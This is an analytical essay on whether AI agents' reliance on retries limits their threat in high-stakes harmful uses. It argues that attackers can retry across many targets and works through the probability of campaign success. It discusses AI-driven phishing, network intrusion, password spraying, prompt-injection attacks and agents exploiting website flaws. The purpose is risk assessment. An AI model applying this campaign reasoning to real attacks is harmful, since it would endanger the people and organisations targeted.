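# Retrying across many targets in harmful uses of AI

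## Why high-stakes settings are said to allow no second try

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more of it) connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The agent takes an action, observes the result and uses it to choose the next action, repeating this until it reaches its goal or runs out of time or money. Companies use agents to write software and handle customer requests. Criminals and hostile states can use them to break into computer networks, persuade people of falsehoods, or send phishing messages, which trick the recipient into handing over a password or a payment.

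AI agents very often succeed by trying something, failing and trying something else. Some people find this reassuring about harmful uses. They argue that an agent that relies on retries should be weakest where the stakes are highest, because a mistake there is final. Others reply that a mistake can be final for one victim but barely set back the attacker, who can move on to another. The two sides disagree about whether an attempt on a new victim counts as a second try.

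### Planning ahead and trial and error

Planning ahead means working out a whole sequence of actions before taking any of them, and checking that each will still be possible when its turn comes. Trial and error in the environment means taking an action, seeing what happens and adjusting. Someone assembling a wardrobe can read all the instructions first, or can start screwing panels together and take them apart if the door doesn't fit. Most agents lean towards trial and error. In ReAct, a very common design, the model writes a little reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In plan-and-act, a rival design, the model writes a complete plan and then follows it.

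An action is irreversible if nothing the agent does afterwards can restore the earlier state. Sending an email is an everyday example, because the sender can apologise but the recipient has already read it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), which compares real and simulated environments as places for agents to learn, lists web agents that wrongly submit, delete or send something alongside robots that damage objects and cars that hit pedestrians. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A user can notice and discard a chatbot's wrong statement, but an agent with tools turns the same error into a change in the world. An early change of this kind also limits which corrections are possible later.

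### The reassuring argument

The argument seldom appears written out whole. Its parts lie scattered through papers on planning and safety, and put together they run like this:

1. Agents owe much of their competence to trial and error, and comparatively little to planning ahead.
2. Trial and error works only where the agent can try again after a failure.
3. High-stakes settings deny second tries, because mistakes there are irreversible.
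4. Therefore agents that plan poorly pose a limited threat where the stakes are high.

Recent evidence for premise 1 comes from *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, though often after many tries. One of the weaker agents, running on mimo-v2.6-pro, was rejected 468 times for choosing an invalid building site before seven of its siting commands succeeded. Agents did worse on long jobs where no error message prompted the next step, such as assembling a 37-piece structure in four stages, which takes hundreds of gathering and hauling actions. Even agents that read the relevant documentation early on lost track of its details later.

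An older paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues, 2024), makes the best-known case against planning ability. It argues that language models retrieve plausible plans from their training text instead of constructing them. Only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote for a set of standard problems ran without error and reached the goal. The score fell further when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Newer models do far better on the same kind of puzzle, but the paper's explanation for the successes others had reported is less dated. It held that many of these results came from tasks with a single simple goal or from a world that was "forgiving and ergodic", which means roughly that a wrong move leaves every other state still within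 reach. If so, the published evidence of agents' planning ability partly reflected their chances to retry.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) tests the planning claims more strictly, using 50 tasks described in plain language, such as stacking blocks, routing parcels and assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task has a hidden formal model written in PDDL, the standard notation of automated planning. The model determines whether an action is possible, whether the goal has been reached and whether any plan exists. In the offline condition, the system had to submit a complete plan. In the online condition, an agent acted step by step through tools and could check the current state at any time within a budget of calls, but its first impossible action ended the episode.

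The best offline system solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), while the best online agent, which used the same model, GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%). The paper proves that an online agent can always read the task, work out the full plan as an offline system would and then carry it out, so the shortfall lay in how the agents behaved. They looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and an impossible action ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks. Another ten tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in 32 of 360 episodes (9%). They wrongly gave up once in 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks.

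The test covered GPT-4o, its smaller sibling and two Gemini 2.0 models, which the researchers chose because none had been trained for long reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026. Failing a run at the first impossible action also lowers the online scores, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a rule which merely reported the error would favour the agents. They call it an open question whether the agents would then recover. The test does show that these agents, when not allowed to recover, scored lower than the same models did by planning.

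### What a retry is worth

A retry can help in two different ways, so Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds. An experiment on Blocksworld, an old puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, separates the two fairly well. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 102 of these puzzles with three minutes for each. In the direct arm, the model wrote a complete plan and a separate program checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started over without being told what was wrong. In the agentic arm, the model made one move at a time in a simulator, saw the resulting position after each move, and could reset the puzzle.

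Direct planning solved 65 puzzles (63.7%), the agentic arm solved 68 (66.7%), and a conventional planning program solved 85.3%. The agentic arm used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as direct planning, about 255,000 compared with 45,000. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of the feedback. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent gets information from outside the model that helps it find the fault. In the simulator, the agent learned only that a move was legal and what the blocks now looked like, not whether it was getting closer to a solution. In six runs the agent stopped early because it concluded that the puzzle had no solution, but the direct arm solved four of those six puzzles. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the study had no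 arm with richer feedback. The gain was only three puzzles, from one model and a single run per puzzle, which is too little to establish that stepwise feedback helped at all.

The direct arm also retried, but it learned nothing from its failed attempts. On the puzzles it solved, the median number of attempts was two, so at least half of its solutions came after a failure. Retrying can therefore help simply by giving the model a fresh draw, as long as each draw has some chance of success and something can reliably tell success from failure. Retrying can also help by providing information, but that requires feedback that points to the fault. On the puzzles the direct arm never solved, the median was 15 attempts, which illustrates how little fresh draws help when each has almost no chance of success.

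### Where the third premise comes from

Published statements of premise 3 are easy to find, but most are brief. Kambhampati and colleagues warned in passing, in an introduction, that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues come closer to the premise. One of the designs they tested, Reflexion, normally lets an agent fail, write itself a note about the failure and start over. They confined it to a single episode, partly because "a deployed agent cannot retry after an unsafe act", but gave no argument for that claim. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* lists the premise in a table of reasons why learning in real environments is hard. A neighbouring entry is that many real environments are hard to run in parallel, because robots are few and online services are hard to copy in batches.

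One related claim is properly argued, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). Most learning algorithms that guarantee good performance do so by trying every possible behaviour, which is harmless only if the learner can make up for any error later. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No learner can guarantee a good result there by experiment, because a wrong first choice is permanent.

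They give the agent a mentor it can ask what to do in unfamiliar situations, and assume that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero over time. The important part for premise 3 is that trial and error comes with no guarantee when the agent has no resets, no help and no prior knowledge.

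This argument is sound for a learner on one unbroken run that never returns to its starting point. It supports the designer of a surgical robot, who cannot accept even one catastrophe. It fits less well with bioterrorism and high-stakes cyberattacks, which the paper lists among irreparable errors. A successful cyberattack is a catastrophe for the victim, but for the attacker the error is an attack that fails, and the proof does not address whether that failure is final. Writers assume the third premise more often than they defend it, and those who defend it are thinking about accidents.

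### How much one wrong step costs

Two kinds of good evidence still support the premise. The first comes from *SABER*, in which Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether all of an agent's actions matter equally to its failures. They studied runs on τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from those that only gather information. For each run, they measured how much the number of actions of each kind differed from that in a successful reference run. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to relate these differences to the odds of success.

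Each additional deviation in state-changing actions lowered the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks, depending on which of three models (Qwen3-Thinking, GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet) ran the agent. An unnecessary look-up had little effect by comparison. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so the risk is concentrated in a small part of each run. One passage of the paper gives the 96% figure for an airline case instead, so it is not entirely clear which task set was harsher.

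A cut in the odds of success lowers the success rate by a smaller percentage. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 92% leaves 0.32 to 1, a success rate of about 24%, and cutting them by 96% leaves a rate of about 14%. That is still a severe drop for one step, but two things weaken it as evidence for premise 3. First, some changes can be reversed, since an airline can often rebook a cancelled seat. Second, part of the association is close to automatic, because a run that issues one refund too many has thereby failed to do what the customer wanted. The remedy in *SABER* includes asking the user to confirm each state-changing action before the agent takes it. The full set of safeguards raised Qwen3-Thinking's success by 7% to 28% relative to its own baseline, depending on the task set.

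The second sort of evidence concerns dead ends. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, call ReAct agents "highly ineffective" where a few mistakes can put the goal out of reach for good, and they give a simple reason. Let *q* be the probability that a single step leaves the goal still reachable. If the task needs at least *T* steps, the probability of success is at most *q* multiplied by itself *T* times:

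P(success) ≤ *q*^*T*, where *q* = (1 − ε_p)(1 − ε_s δ_b) + ε_p ε_s δ_r

Here ε_p is the probability that the agent plans a move into a dead end, and ε_s is the probability that it makes a different move from the one it planned, since language models choose their output partly at random. Such a slip turns a good plan into a bad move with probability δ_b and a bad plan into a good move with probability δ_r. Small errors compound under this formula. An agent that avoids dead ends on 95% of its steps gets through 20 steps about 36% of the time and 50 steps about 8% of the time.

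Jeong and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse but cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there. They compared ReAct and plan-and-act with their own system, TAPE. TAPE has the model draft several plans, merges them into a graph, uses a conventional solver to pick a route, and then forces the model to make exactly the chosen move. All three ran on the small model gpt-4.1-mini.

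| Design | Planned moves into a dead end | Moves that departed from the plan | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-act | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46% |

Designs that planned less before moving did worse, as the reassuring argument predicts. It is less clear how strongly this result carries over to better models, since in a separate comparison of several models, ReAct's success on Sokoban rose with model ability, from 22% to 66%. The irrecoverable failures are also low-stakes, such as jammed boxes in Sokoban and exhausted time or tool-call budgets in other tasks.

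### A premise about targets and a conclusion about goals

In a Sokoban benchmark, an agent that jams a box in a corner can no longer solve that puzzle, but it moves on to the next one. A researcher measuring success rates treats each puzzle as a data point, but for someone who needs only one solved puzzle, no matter which, each new puzzle is another try, and even a 5% success rate could be enough given many puzzles.

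The same shift happens in the reassuring argument between steps 3 and 4. A target here is the person, organisation or system at which an attacker directs one attempt. Premise 3 is true of targets. A company cannot take back customer records that have leaked, and an employee who has seen through a fraudulent message is unlikely to fall for it the next morning. Step 4 applies the premise to the attacker's goal, which may be to get any company's records or anyone's password. An attacker can still pursue a goal like that after losing any one target.

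Research on safe deployment did not need to distinguish the target from the goal. When a surgical robot fails a patient or a booking agent fails a customer, success with the next person does not make up for it. Target and goal also coincide for some attackers, such as a spy who wants one particular person's files. The claim that humanity gets only one try with advanced AI likewise describes a case in which everyone shares a single target. In other cases, whether high stakes rule out a second try depends on how many other targets would serve the attacker just as well and how much the attacker loses with each failure.

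## Retrying on one target and retrying across many

A retry is an attempt that follows a failed attempt and serves the same goal. An agent retries on one target when it returns to the target where it just failed, and across targets when it pursues the same goal on a new one. Whether an attempt counts as a retry therefore depends on how the goal is described. A car thief who gives up and forges a cheque instead is retrying if he wanted money, but starting something new if he wanted a car.

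Software engineers already use "retry" this way. A large online service has many machines that can answer the same request, and overloaded machines reject requests. *Handling Overload*, a chapter by Google engineers, uses "retry" for sending a rejected request again, even though the second attempt will probably reach a different machine. The engineers allow three attempts per request, because three overloaded machines in a row suggest that the whole datacentre is overloaded. When a shared cause like this makes attempts fail at every target, switching targets doesn't help.

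Research on agents mostly concerns retries on one target. In *WebOperator* (2025), a web-browsing agent could step back from a bad route and try another, and about 40% of its successful tasks needed at least one step back. If an action had permanently changed a website, the agent had to restart its search from the changed state. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), an earlier method of the same kind, also addresses the difficulty of recovering from a wrong action that has led to a bad state. A failure on one target can therefore make later attempts on it less likely to succeed, but it usually doesn't affect a new target.

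### What a new target gives the agent

Suppose an agent fails to get a password from an employee at one company and then writes to an employee at another. The second attempt may succeed by luck alone, because models vary their output and people vary in how carefully they read. An approach that works 2% of the time still has a 2% chance on the second attempt. The model in the Blocksworld experiment was in much the same position when it started a plan over without learning what was wrong.

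The second employee may also be easier to fool. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. A first attempt then succeeds 10% of the time. After ten failures at one target, that target is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt there has about a 2% chance, compared with 10% at a new target. In this example, the agent does better by moving on, even though it has learned nothing about how to write a better message.

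Finally, the agent may have learned something from the first failure and changed its approach. Transfer is how much a lesson from one target raises the chance of success at the next. It can be high, for instance when two companies use the same software, or close to zero when the lesson concerns one person's habits.

An outsider who sees only the successes will struggle to tell these explanations apart. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) covers human attackers who hijack one employee's email account and use it to phish others. The median attacker gained one new account for every 542 fellow employees contacted, while the most efficient gained one for every 26. That attacker may have written better messages, found a more trusting workplace or been lucky, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

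Criminologists face a similar problem in explaining why some people suffer crime repeatedly. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, distinguish between an earlier crime raising the risk of another and an earlier crime only revealing a risk that already existed. For an attacker who moves between targets, the order of attempts can help separate learning from weak targets. An agent that is learning should succeed more often with practice on targets of similar difficulty. If it succeeds only because some targets are weak, it should succeed against those targets as often in early attempts as in late ones. The comparison is unreliable if the agent picks the easiest targets first, because its targets get harder as its skill grows.

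*What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of a game in which players attack one another's defences with prompt injections (text meant to make a language model ignore its instructions), provides some evidence that people carry lessons between targets. Players who had received an attack used the same text against someone else within a week in 18% of cases when the attack had succeeded, compared with 1.4% when it had nearly succeeded. This is good evidence that a method spreads from one encounter to the next. But because players rarely copied near misses, it is weak evidence that they learn from failure, which a retry requires. The percentages also count copied attacks whether or not the copies succeeded.

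### What the agent has changed and what it knows

A failed attempt can change two things, the world and the agent's information about it. Zhai, Li and Wang separate them in a theory of how agents should respond when a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. In Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, the world state covers whatever the agent's actions have changed outside it. The epistemic state covers its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. They sort actions by what each does to the world:

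| Class | Effect on the world | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | The agent can make up for it, at a cost | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it at a tolerable price | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

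Their main result is that a better planner cannot help an agent recover from an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, because the action has permanently reduced the set of outcomes the agent can still reach. Whether this supports the reassuring argument depends on which outcomes the instructions accept. If the goal is to get into company A, and a failed attempt leads A to close every gap, no acceptable outcome remains. If the goal is to get into A, B or C, the same failure rules out only the outcomes at A, and the agent can still try B and C.

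Some changes in the world are irreversible, but Zhai and colleagues treat the agent's information as data, which an operator can always roll back by cutting the agent's context to an earlier point. They care about this because an agent may need to discard a mistaken line of thought, whereas an attacker cares that the operator can also keep the data. An employee who reports a fraudulent message may be permanently harder to fool, but the agent still has its record of what the employee objected to.

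But the record survives only if something stores it, and a fresh copy of the agent starts without it unless the operator passes on its notes. Much of what an agent learns, such as a map of one company's network, applies only to the target it failed on and is useless elsewhere even if it is stored. The agent also can't recover the tokens and time it spent. Zhai and colleagues leave these out of the agent's state because they don't affect how far to roll back, but they matter to an attacker with a budget.

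Their experiment gives a rough idea of how starting over affects quality and wasted work. On simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, an agent that undid everything and began again scored 3.17 out of 5 for quality. An agent that went back only to the earliest conflict scored 3.07, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The restarting agent discarded an average of 11.4 finished steps, and the other discarded 0.8. Moving to a new target is a similar restart, except that the agent can keep what it knows. These results may not hold for an intrusion that takes hundreds of steps.

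### Irreversible for whom

In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the initial state, regardless of who has to carry them out. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, judge reversibility for a named principal, the party whose authority and means of recovery are in question. For exact restoration, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last requirement because its readers may remember it.

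Whether an action can be undone depends in practice on which party is considered. Waghmare and Sufi wrote draft labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. The review cannot show which labels were right, because its one reviewer mostly approved an AI's suggestions.

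A fraudster and a victim have opposite interests. If the attempt succeeds, the victim loses money and may never recover it, while the fraudster has nothing he wants to undo. If it fails, the victim is warier and the fraudster has lost one name from a list. An act is irreversible for the target if nobody can return that target to its earlier state, whether or not the attacker can still reach the goal.

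The expert interviewed in *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (2025) says that most cyberattacks are temporary and reversible, because victims can work out what happened and repair the damage. That is plausible when an attack disrupts a service, but restoring files from a backup does not undo a leak of records.

### When a new target counts as a retry

After a failure, an attempt at a new target gives the attacker a real second try only if every target would serve the goal, the agent survived the failure, and the failure did not put the other targets on guard.

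Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) deals with a related problem in experiments. A scientist cannot both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them at the same moment, so the effect on that person is never directly observable. One workaround is to use the same unit twice. This works for a light switch, because its response is stable over time and isn't affected by earlier flicks, but it works badly for an employee who has just recognised a fraud. The other workaround is to use a second unit and assume that the two respond alike.

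The comparison with attackers is imperfect. Holland's scientist needs units that respond alike, while an attacker needs targets that are equally useful and benefits if they respond differently, because some will be weaker. Similar targets make it easier to apply lessons from one to the next, but they also make it more likely that whatever stopped the agent at the first target will stop it at the rest.

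Retrying depends on the campaign, meaning all the attempts that serve one goal, surviving a failure more than on any one copy of the agent surviving it. If an email provider closes an account, the copy using it may stop, but the operator can open another account, load the same notes and carry on. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a mathematical treatment of layered defences, allows for attackers who return after defenders have detected and removed them. Arresting the operator would normally end the campaign.

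The textbook chapter *Crime Science* uses the term "wolf" problems for offenders who attack a series of different targets, such as a robber who goes from bank to bank. The term comes from a classification by John Eck and William Spelman. The managers of the robbed banks may improve their security, but the robber moves on to others. If every bank hears of the first robbery and reacts, the robber is less likely to succeed at a new bank but can still try.

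These conditions determine when an attacker *can* try again elsewhere, but human offenders often don't. Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of crime prevention projects in 2008 and, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found that crime had shifted in some way in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it. The benefits of a project spread beyond the places it covered slightly more often, in 27% of instances. Shifts to other targets appeared in 33%. In *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, the same centre objects that the theory of displacement assumes offenders are compelled to commit crime whatever stands in their way. That assumption describes burglars poorly. It may better fit an AI agent instructed to continue until it succeeds, particularly where the next target takes almost no effort to reach, but we can't tell from the crime figures.

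### Five hard cases

A fraudster who wants money from any customer of a bank is retrying when he turns from one customer to the next, even though customers differ in wealth and wariness. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes untargeted attackers who "do not care about who the victim is". Thirty-five attackers in the lateral phishing study behaved this way, writing mostly to people outside the hijacked account's organisation who had little connection to its owner. The case for calling the fraudster's attempts retries is weaker if the bank notices the first ones and warns everyone.

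A spy who wants one ministry's files can try many of its employees, and may need only one of them to make a mistake. *Common cyber attacks* notes that a persistent attacker may also repeat stages of an attack while probing for a weakness. *Many Phish in the C* (2018) models an attacker who wants information that only certain staff can reach. A first round of phishing may fool one of those staff, fool a colleague whose account yields inside information, or achieve nothing. Fooling a colleague is likelier than fooling the right person directly, and the attacker can use the inside information to write a more convincing message. If the round achieves nothing, the attacker is in the same position as before and sends more emails.

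So the spy has to get into this particular ministry, but can do it through any of its employees. The model assumes that a failed round doesn't affect later ones, which favors the attacker. Employees of one ministry share a security team, and a single report can put all of them on guard. The spy's later attempts are therefore easier to disrupt than the fraudster's, even if both send the same number of messages.

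A blackmailer with one victim has the fewest options. He can repeat the threat, which is a retry on one target, but the victim now knows about him and may have gone to the police. If he publishes the secret, he loses his hold over the victim, so carrying out the threat is irreversible for him as well. Holland warned that an average effect across many units may be irrelevant to someone who cares about one particular unit. The success rate of blackmail in general is likewise of little use to this blackmailer. If he had secrets about a hundred people and wanted money from any of them, he would be in the fraudster's position.

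Password spraying is harder to classify because it involves both kinds of retrying. CISA's *ACSC Releases Advisory on Password Spraying Attacks* (2019), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as trying a single password on many accounts before trying a second. Each new account is a retry across targets, and returning to the first account with the second password is a retry on one target. The attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess and relies on some account having a weak password. Spreading the guesses avoids the lockouts that repeated failures on one account would trigger. Limiting attempts per account therefore protects any particular account better than it protects the accounts as a group.

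The reverse case is many agents working on one target. Ten agents that attack a system at the same moment make ten attempts but no retries, since no attempt follows a failure. If they share notes and later attempts build on earlier ones, the campaign is retrying even if no single agent tries twice. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* shows how much building on earlier attempts can matter. In a simple case where a defence stays broken after one defeat, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts as there are defences, or 20 for ten defences. An attacker who passes each defence half the time but has to pass all ten in a single run needs 1,024 attempts on average. Because the agents still share a target, one patch or alarm can stop them all, and every attempt gives the same defender a chance to notice.

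### The reply that these are separate tasks

A defender of the reassuring argument can accept all of this and still deny that attacking a new target counts as a retry. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent goes back to the same program, keeps the parts that work and repairs the rest. Agents became successful through this kind of trial and error. An agent that moves from company A to company B loses its progress inside A and has to start again from the first step. If it has an 8% chance of completing a 50-step intrusion at A, it has the same 8% chance at B. On this view, a campaign against a thousand companies is a thousand tasks with one attempt each, and an agent that is bad at such tasks stays bad at them however many it tries.

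The reply is right that fresh attempts do not make an agent more competent, and that a thousand attempts at something nearly impossible may well produce nothing. It is also right to distinguish preserving progress from preserving information. But neither point refutes the claim that the attacker has more tries.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the attempts. Two people who agree on the success rate per target, the number of targets, the transfer between them and the risk that a failure ends the campaign will expect the same number of victims, even if they use different terms. Similarly, Google's load-balancing policies do not distinguish a retry from a new request, although the program that sent the request keeps count of its attempts.

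Whether attempts on different targets are called retries or separate tasks matters when someone uses the label to predict an outcome. A low success rate per target does not imply a low chance of success for the campaign, even if the attempts are called separate tasks. Calling them retries is also no reason to assume that the agent improves as it goes. A researcher could test for improvement by giving an agent a series of unfamiliar simulated targets of similar difficulty, keeping its notes in one arm and wiping them after each target in the other. If both arms did equally well on the twentieth target, "separate tasks" would accurately describe how the agent performs, and a score from isolated trials would be a fair estimate of its success rate per target. If the agent with notes did better, isolated trials would underestimate what it could do late in a campaign.

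## The arithmetic of spreading attempts over many targets

An agent that fails against nearly every target can still have a good chance of succeeding against at least one. That chance depends on the number of targets, how much they differ, whether one cause can make every attempt fail, and how many steps each attempt takes.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of *n* targets. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and what happens at one target has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case the campaign has succeeded at least once:

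P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a campaign makes one attempt on each of 300 targets, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The campaign therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per target | Targets for a 50% chance | Targets for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
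| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

When an agent has a low probability *p* of succeeding against each target, it needs to try roughly 3/*p* targets for a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent with a tenth of that success rate needs about ten times as many targets, and the extra attempts may or may not be worthwhile.

Some goals need more than one success. The average number of successes is *n* × *p*, which is three in the example. An attacker who needs five hacked accounts has only about an 18% chance of getting them from 300 targets.

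The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failures. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so ten straight failures barely rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures. A short test therefore can't distinguish an agent that will never succeed from one with a 1% success rate, which would probably succeed at least once across 300 targets.

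### When targets differ in unknown ways

If every target had the same success rate and every try were independent, the agent would have the same chance of at least one success whether it tried 300 targets once each or one target 300 times. Real targets differ, and an attacker often can't tell from outside which ones are weak.

In an extreme case, 1 target in 100 always yields and the rest never do. An agent that tries one random target 100 times succeeds 1% of the time, the same as if it had tried once, because every later try repeats the first result. If it instead tries 100 random targets once each, the chance that at least one yields is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

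Spreading is better in general, not only in this extreme case. Let *p* now vary from target to target. Then

mean of (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ (1 − mean *p*)^*n*

The left side is the chance that an attacker fails every time when making *n* tries at one random target, and the right side is the same chance when making a single try at each of *n* random targets. So the attacker who keeps trying one target is at least as likely to fail every time. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any curve that bends upwards, as (1 − *p*)^*n* does when *n* is two or more. The two sides are equal only if all targets have the same success rate. For two tries, the gap is exactly the variance of *p*, which measures how much the targets' success rates differ.

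An attacker who stays with one target needs only a few tries if it is easy and will probably fail even with many if it is hard. An attacker who spreads the tries gets a mixture of easy and hard targets and needs only one of the easy ones to yield. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half of all targets and no chance on the rest, ten tries at one random target succeed about 45% of the time, while single tries at ten random targets succeed about 65% of the time.

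The inequality assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If each failure at a target brings the attacker closer to getting in, staying may be better, because moving on loses that progress. An attacker who already knows which target is weak also does better by staying with it.

Conventional automated attacks come close to the extreme case. Andrew Lohn points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that if a worm or botnet keeps using the same technique on one target, defences that stop it once will usually stop it every time. He also considers AI agents inventive enough to make each attempt different. Their attempts at one target would be closer to independent, so the advantage of moving to another target would shrink. It would not disappear, because some targets would still be harder than others for every approach.

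An early experiment shows how uneven targets can be. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built copies of websites with 15 different security flaws and gave agents five tries at each, of up to ten minutes. They counted a flaw as exploited if one try succeeded, because a real attack needs to work only once. An agent running on GPT-4 succeeded in 42.7% of its tries and exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) within five.

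If all 15 flaws had been equally hard, a model with a 42.7% success rate would have been expected to exploit about 94% of them, or 14, within five tries each. Instead, all 32 successes fell on the same 11 flaws, and all 20 tries at the other four failed. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded twice in 75 tries, both times on the same flaw. These models are long out of date, but their results show that putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated tries at one target can be misleading.

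Fang and colleagues also report that, on one of the flaws, an agent that didn't start with the right type of attack never tried it later. Starting over helped by giving the agent another chance to start with the right one.

### When one cause stops every attempt

Attempts at different targets may fail together. A method might rely on a software flaw that the maker has already fixed everywhere, or on a story that no recipient would believe. Let *s* be the probability that the method works at all, and *p* the success rate per target if it does:

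P(at least one success) = *s* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The part in brackets can approach 1 but never exceed it, so the campaign's chance of success never exceeds *s*. If there is a 50% chance that the method works at all, the campaign's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many targets it tries. With *p* at 1%, the chance is 47.5% for 300 targets and just under 50% for 3,000.

Ignoring the shared cause would give badly wrong estimates here. The success rate per target, averaged over the two possibilities, is 0.5%. Putting that average into the simple formula gives a 78% chance of at least one success with 300 targets and near certainty with 3,000.

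Both calculations give the same average number of victims, 1.5 for 300 targets. With a shared cause, however, about half of all campaigns get nobody and the rest get about three victims each. The shared cause therefore matters a great deal to an attacker who needs one success, but much less to an insurer who adds up the losses from many unrelated campaigns.

Adding targets doesn't solve the problem because the attacker is still using one method, just as an attacker who keeps returning to one target still faces the same defences. The remedy is to spread attempts over methods as well. If each method works with probability one half, independently of the others, two methods raise the ceiling on the chance of success to 75%, and five raise it to 97%.

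It is unclear how far agents can supply methods that differ enough from one another. Lohn writes that AI promises to bring originality to large-scale attacks, which is a reasonable guess about where the technology is heading. But copies of one model share the same training, and so probably many of the same blind spots. A thousand copies may therefore be closer to one attacker with one method than to a thousand attackers with different methods.

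Some shared causes affect more targets than others. A spam filter at one email provider stops only messages to that provider's customers, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing targets who use other providers. A shared cause may also arise partway through a campaign if a failed attempt alerts the defenders of the remaining targets, a risk the formula leaves out.

### Attempts that take several steps

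Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps. If an attempt needs *k* steps in a row, each succeeds with probability *r*, and one failure ends the attempt, then the success rate per target is

*p* = *r*^*k*

This is the same compounding that Jeong and colleagues found with dead ends. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 2.8% of the time, so an attacker would need 105 targets for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 80% a step, 27 targets are enough. An attack with twenty steps at 50% each succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3.1 million targets.

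| Success rate per step | Targets for a 95% chance, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,067 | 3.1 million | 3.4 quadrillion |
| 70% | 105 | 3,753 | 167 million |
| 80% | 27 | 259 | 210,000 |
| 90% | 7 | 24 | 580 |
| 95% | 4 | 7 | 38 |

Each extra step multiplies the number of targets needed by roughly 1/*r*, where *r* is the success rate per step. The number doubles at 50% but rises by only about 11% at 90%. With ten times as many targets, an attacker can manage about three more steps at 50%, ten more at 80% and 22 more at 90%, so extra targets help a fairly reliable agent much more than an unreliable one. On a 20-step attempt, improving the success rate from 70% to 80% per step helps the attacker about as much as having 14 times as many targets.

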